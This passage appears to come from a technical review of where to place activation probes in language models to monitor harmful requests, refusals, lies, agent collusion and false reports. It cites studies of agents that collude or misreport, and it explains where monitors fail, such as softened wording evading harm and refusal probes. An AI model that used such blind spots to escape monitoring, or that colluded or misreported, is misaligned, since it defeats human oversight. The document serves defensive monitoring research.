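| Chen and colleagues | user's opinion, model's answer | Llama-3.1-8B | end of prompt | from about 38% | from 53% | patching, logit lens |
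| Sofroniew and colleagues | user's emotion, reply's emotion | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | user's last full stop, then last template token | about 67%, the only depth compared | about 67%, at the later token | emotion vectors |
| Mishra and colleagues | harmful request, refusal | 15 open models | last template token | below 40% | from 40–50%, strongest near the end | Latent Guard at each layer |
| Jayabahu | secret bit, model's lie | Gemma-2-9B | end of prompt | 10–100% | from the middle, clearest at the last layer | probes trained on honest answers |
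| Wen and colleagues | attack, compliance | Qwen3-4B | end of prompt | every depth | little effect up to 50%, peak at 67% | probes, patching |
| Li and colleagues | obstacle, false report | Qwen3-14B | agent's tokens before the decisive step | not separated | all layers together (AUROC 0.89) | detector on stacked layers, steering |
| Mohsin and Rahman | instruction to collude, decision | Qwen3-14B | end of agent's message | 40–50%, the only depths used | 40–50% | probes trained on different comparisons |

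At a fixed position just before the reply, content is usually readable in early layers and often stays readable to the end. The coming behaviour appears around the middle and becomes clearer with depth. A search for a behaviour signal should therefore start with the second half of the model. Only the studies by Mishra, Jayabahu and Wen and their colleagues support this pattern with both a fixed position and cases where the content and behaviour labels disagree. In Chen and colleagues' opinion runs, the model always gave the user's answer, so reading the signal at 38% depth as content rather than behaviour is an interpretation.

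There are several exceptions. False examples changed the predictions of Pythia-6.9B and GPT-NeoX-20B at 23–30% depth. In two of the models Jayabahu tested, the probe trained on honest answers still followed the truth at the last layer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, moving to a later token was enough to change whose emotion the vectors reflected. Replications in open models showed that the depth of an emotion signal doesn't transfer reliably between models. The best layer for detecting injected text ranged from 6% to 94% depth across models of similar design.

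### The layer with the best score

The usual way to choose a layer is cross-validation. McKenzie and colleagues split their synthetic training prompts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the other in each round, and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They chose it in an earlier run than the sweep they published, where accuracy peaks at layer 30. Accuracy declines slowly after that peak, so the difference of one layer hardly matters.

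Cross-validation is better at finding a readable signal than at showing what the signal is. McKenzie and colleagues removed training prompts that a word-counting classifier could label too easily, but their probe still flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors. It stopped flagging the message when they deleted "emergency". All five parts of the training data came from the same generator, so a cue that worked in four would probably work in the fifth.

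Choosing a layer by cross-validated accuracy can select one that represents the prompt's content when the developer wants to predict the model's behaviour. Suppose a developer wants to predict refusals and, of 1,000 prompts, 480 are harmful and refused, 480 are harmless and answered, 20 are harmful and answered, and 20 are harmless and refused. At one layer, a probe detects harm perfectly and nothing else, so it matches the refusal label on the first 960 prompts (96%) but on none of the other 40. At a later layer, another probe detects the coming refusal with 95% accuracy in each of the four groups, so it gets 38 of those 40 right. Cross-validation would still select the earlier layer, because its probe is 96% accurate overall and the later layer's probe is 95% accurate.

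Averaging the accuracies of the four groups would reverse that choice:

content probe: (100 + 100 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 50%

behaviour probe: (95 + 95 + 95 + 95) / 4 = 95%

This doesn't require a larger dataset, though accuracies based on 20 prompts are rough.

Scores on familiar data may not distinguish between token positions. Mishra and colleagues' activation monitors all had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on held-out prompts from the sources of their training data, at both the last instruction token and the last template token. But the two positions gave very different results when harm and refusal diverged.

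The search can also pick a layer where the probe detects particular words rather than what the text means. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) looked for implied harm in instructions to models that control robots. When the search could use any layer, it tended to pick layers near the input, and for one model it chose layer 0 in four of five training splits, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. Layer 0 holds the token vectors before the network has processed them, so the probe could only be recognising words. Setting a minimum depth excludes layer 0, but the search could still pick a later layer that carries the same cue.

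Mohsin and Rahman's experiment shows how much the training comparison matters when every probe uses the same layers, in this case 16, 18 and 20 of 40. The published method they tested is trained to separate colluders from ordinary agents, and it could not distinguish colluders from agents that received the same instruction and refused (AUROC 0.46). They then trained a stronger probe with refusers among its negative examples, and a third, the decision probe, only on agents that received identical prompts and chose for themselves whether to collude.

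| Test | Probe with refusers as negatives | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers | AUROC 1.00 | AUROC 0.93 |
| The same messages with the secret instruction and private chat removed | AUROC 0.61 | AUROC 0.73 |
| Identical prompts, joiners against refusers | AUROC 0.86 | AUROC 0.98 |
| Collusion attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The first probe's advantage in the last row is not enough reason to choose it, because every collusion attempt in that test began with a secret instruction, and the probe still flagged 59% of the cases in which the colluders never acted on the instruction. In the first row's test, the refusers also had a note in their prompts saying that they had declined, which the probe could recognise. The second row's test removed that note, so only the agents' own messages differed. The decision probe's 0.73 is better evidence of a decision,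 though the agents' public messages could account for some of it. Removing the instruction also gives both probes unfamiliar inputs.

### A procedure for choosing

The following steps use the pattern in the first table as a starting range and then test what the probe detects.

1. Name the quantity and decide how to check it. "Harm" could mean a harmful request, a coming refusal or harmful help in the finished reply. For a behaviour, let the monitored model write its own reply and judge the whole of it, because a list of refusal phrases will miss refusals in other words.

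2. Build a divergence set with both kinds of disagreement. If it has m cases of one kind and n of the other, a probe with no signal will average an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)). For 20 of each, that is 0.09, so chance alone could easily produce 0.35 or 0.65. With 200 of each, it falls to 0.03.

3. Sweep layers and token positions together. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layers using averages over tokens, but at the layer they chose for sycophancy, a probe on the last token did best. A different layer might have suited that probe better. For high-stakes conversations, probes that used every token scored 0.74 to 0.77 on real data, compared with 0.69 for the last token.

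4. Score every combination separately for content and for behaviour. Use the divergence set for this, and also check the four groups, since one pooled score can hide a complete failure in the smallest of them.

5. Train a text-only classifier on the same examples. Add one that sees only features such as length and position. In the collusion experiment, four such features separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.883, but from refusers with only 0.542. If a text classifier matches a content probe, the probe may still be worth using because it costs less to run.

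6. Fix the layer and position before testing on new data. A sweep over 32 layers and two positions makes 64 attempts, and the best of 64 noisy scores will look better than it is. The new data should have different topics and wording. Then set the threshold on harmless traffic like that of the product. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cautions that a high AUROC doesn't validate an alarm, and cites a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 that can make an agent succeed less often when it intervenes.

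7. Check by steering, using a random direction of the same length as a control. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes a harm direction that at first changed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's judgments. In a repeat with pushes of equal length and a random control, it changed none. The test should measure the behaviour of interest, because a push can alter a model's judgment of a text without altering its reply. A detector that steers poorly may still be a good detector, especially in late layers.

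8. Repeat the sweep for each model, and after major updates. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, refusal depended mainly on harm in two of four models and on broader moral content in a third, while the fourth was unclear. The models also differed in how early they committed to refusing.

Steps 2 and 4 matter most. Being off by a few layers often does little harm, but testing on a divergence set can show that the probe detects the wrong thing altogether.

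### An alarm built from two probes

A developer with both a content probe and a behaviour probe could look for harmful requests that the model is about to answer. The content probe would use the user's message, and the behaviour probe would use the last template token at a layer in the second half of the model. An alarm would sound when the content probe detects harm and the behaviour probe predicts no refusal.

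Take the 1,000 invented prompts again. Suppose that the content probe flags 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, and that the plan probe predicts a refusal for 90% of the refused prompts and 5% of the answered ones. If their errors are independent, the alarms are:

| Group | Prompts | Chance of an alarm | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 480 | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 | 43.2 |
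| Harmless, answered | 480 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 | 22.8 |
| Harmful, answered | 20 | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 17.1 |
| Harmless, refused | 20 | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 0.1 |

That makes about 83 alarms, of which 17 are correct. This is much better than the content probe alone, which would raise 475 alarms to catch 18 of the same 20 prompts. About 43 of the 66 false alarms are harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway, so blocking them doesn't harm honest users.

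Real traffic contains far fewer harmful requests than this. The same probes would raise about 475 false alarms on 10,000 harmless prompts that the model answers. If the model answered one harmful prompt for every 10,000 harmless ones, nearly every alarm would be false, and the alarms would be useful only for choosing which prompts to check again.

The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic. The 90% hit rate is an average over all 500 harmful prompts in the example, and the model refuses 480 of them. The content probe could flag 450 of those 480 and miss all 20 prompts that the model doesn't refuse. Its overall hit rate would still be 90%, but the alarm would catch none of those 20.

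Karne's measurements on Gemma-4-31B suggest that real failures tend to follow this pattern. Softer wording lowered the harm reading on the requests where the alarm depends on it staying high, and the refusal reading fell too. Among indirectly worded harmful requests, the refusal reading averaged 6.3 standard deviations above normal traffic for those the model refused and 2.5 for those it answered.

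With each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, 24% of the answered requests exceeded the harm threshold and 27% exceeded the refusal threshold, so the two-probe alarm could have caught at most 24% of them. If the two readings were independent, it would catch 0.24 × 0.73, or about 18%. If every request above the harm threshold was also above the refusal threshold, it would catch none. Even when Karne loosened the harm threshold to flag 10% of harmless prompts, half of the answered requests stayed below it, so the alarm would still miss at least half.

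Karne did not test this alarm. A request also counted as answered if the model complied in even one of eight attempts, so some of the high refusal readings may have been right about most attempts. But Karne did test pairs of harm monitors on 344 requests that the model answered only when the wording was softer. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict. A linear probe and Latent Guard missed 261 of the same requests, compared with a predicted 246. The excess is small, so most of the shared misses came from each monitor's low hit rate on these requests.

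A second monitor that is less like the first could help. McKenzie and colleagues improved their AUROC by averaging the probe's score with that of a language model that read the text, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. However, Karne's pairs included text classifiers, which also responded to blunt wording. A developer should therefore measure the combined alarm on harmful requests that the monitored model answers, instead of multiplying the two probes' average error rates.

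### Screening inputs, predicting acts and catching false reports

A probe that screens inputs should usually combine tokens from the whole input. The middle layers are a reasonable place to start, and the labels should describe the input text. For injected instructions, the test set also needs matching examples without the injection, taken from the same point in the conversation, because the probe can otherwise identify an attack by when it occurs.

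A probe can also learn which tokens and layers to use. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, first summarise the tokens within each layer ℓ as a vector v_ℓ, then combine the layers:

v = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ v_ℓ

The probe computes the layer weights α_ℓ for each input, and they add up to 1. On toxic prompts in Llama-3.2-3B, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and the share of cases caught, of 80.5, compared with 73.5 for fixed pooling. A larger attention network reached 84.5. The three methods ranked in the same order in two other models. The probe changes the weighting of both tokens and layers, so the gain over fixed pooling might come mostly from the tokens. When the largest probe was trained on a different dataset, its score fell to 72.9, slightly above the 70.8 of a separate safety model with seven billion parameters.

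Some developers won't know which kind of misbehaviour to expect. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) monitors the change from each layer to the next, h_ℓ − h_(ℓ−1), for unusual jumps. It covers every layer because the depth of the disruption varied with the type of misbehaviour and the model. The method doesn't need labelled attacks, but an unusual text could cause a jump as easily as an unusual plan.

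To predict an act, the probe should read the last position before the act begins. For a refusal, that is the last template token, and for an agent's action, it is the end of the text before each tool call. A sweep over layers can start about halfway through the model and should include the last layer. The best training examples have the same prompt but different outcomes, like those from the agents that chose freely in Mohsin and Rahman's experiment.

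For refusals, checking the probability of the next word worked less well than using Latent Guard at the same token. At the same number of false alarms, the probability of a typical refusal word caught 31% of Mishra and colleagues' harmful prompts, while Latent Guard caught 44%. Part of that gain came from refusals in unusual wording.

There is less evidence for agents. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, found that linear probes could forecast both unauthorised actions and later false reports, but monitors that read the text often performed equally well. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. Probes trained only on agents instructed to collude identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995. The probes could not have been detecting an instruction in these agents' prompts, but they may have detected some other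 effect of the changed weights.

A monitor can catch a false report after the agent has written it. The probe then only needs to detect that the report contradicts what came before, which the model has already read. It should therefore read activations at the report's tokens or at a follow-up question about them. If there is no time to search for the best layer, Hollinsworth and colleagues' six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, are a sensible default.

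Forecasting the false report is harder. There is little basis for recommending a particular layer, because Li and colleagues used all the layers together. Testing each layer separately on runs with the same obstacle but different outcomes would give developers a better place to start.
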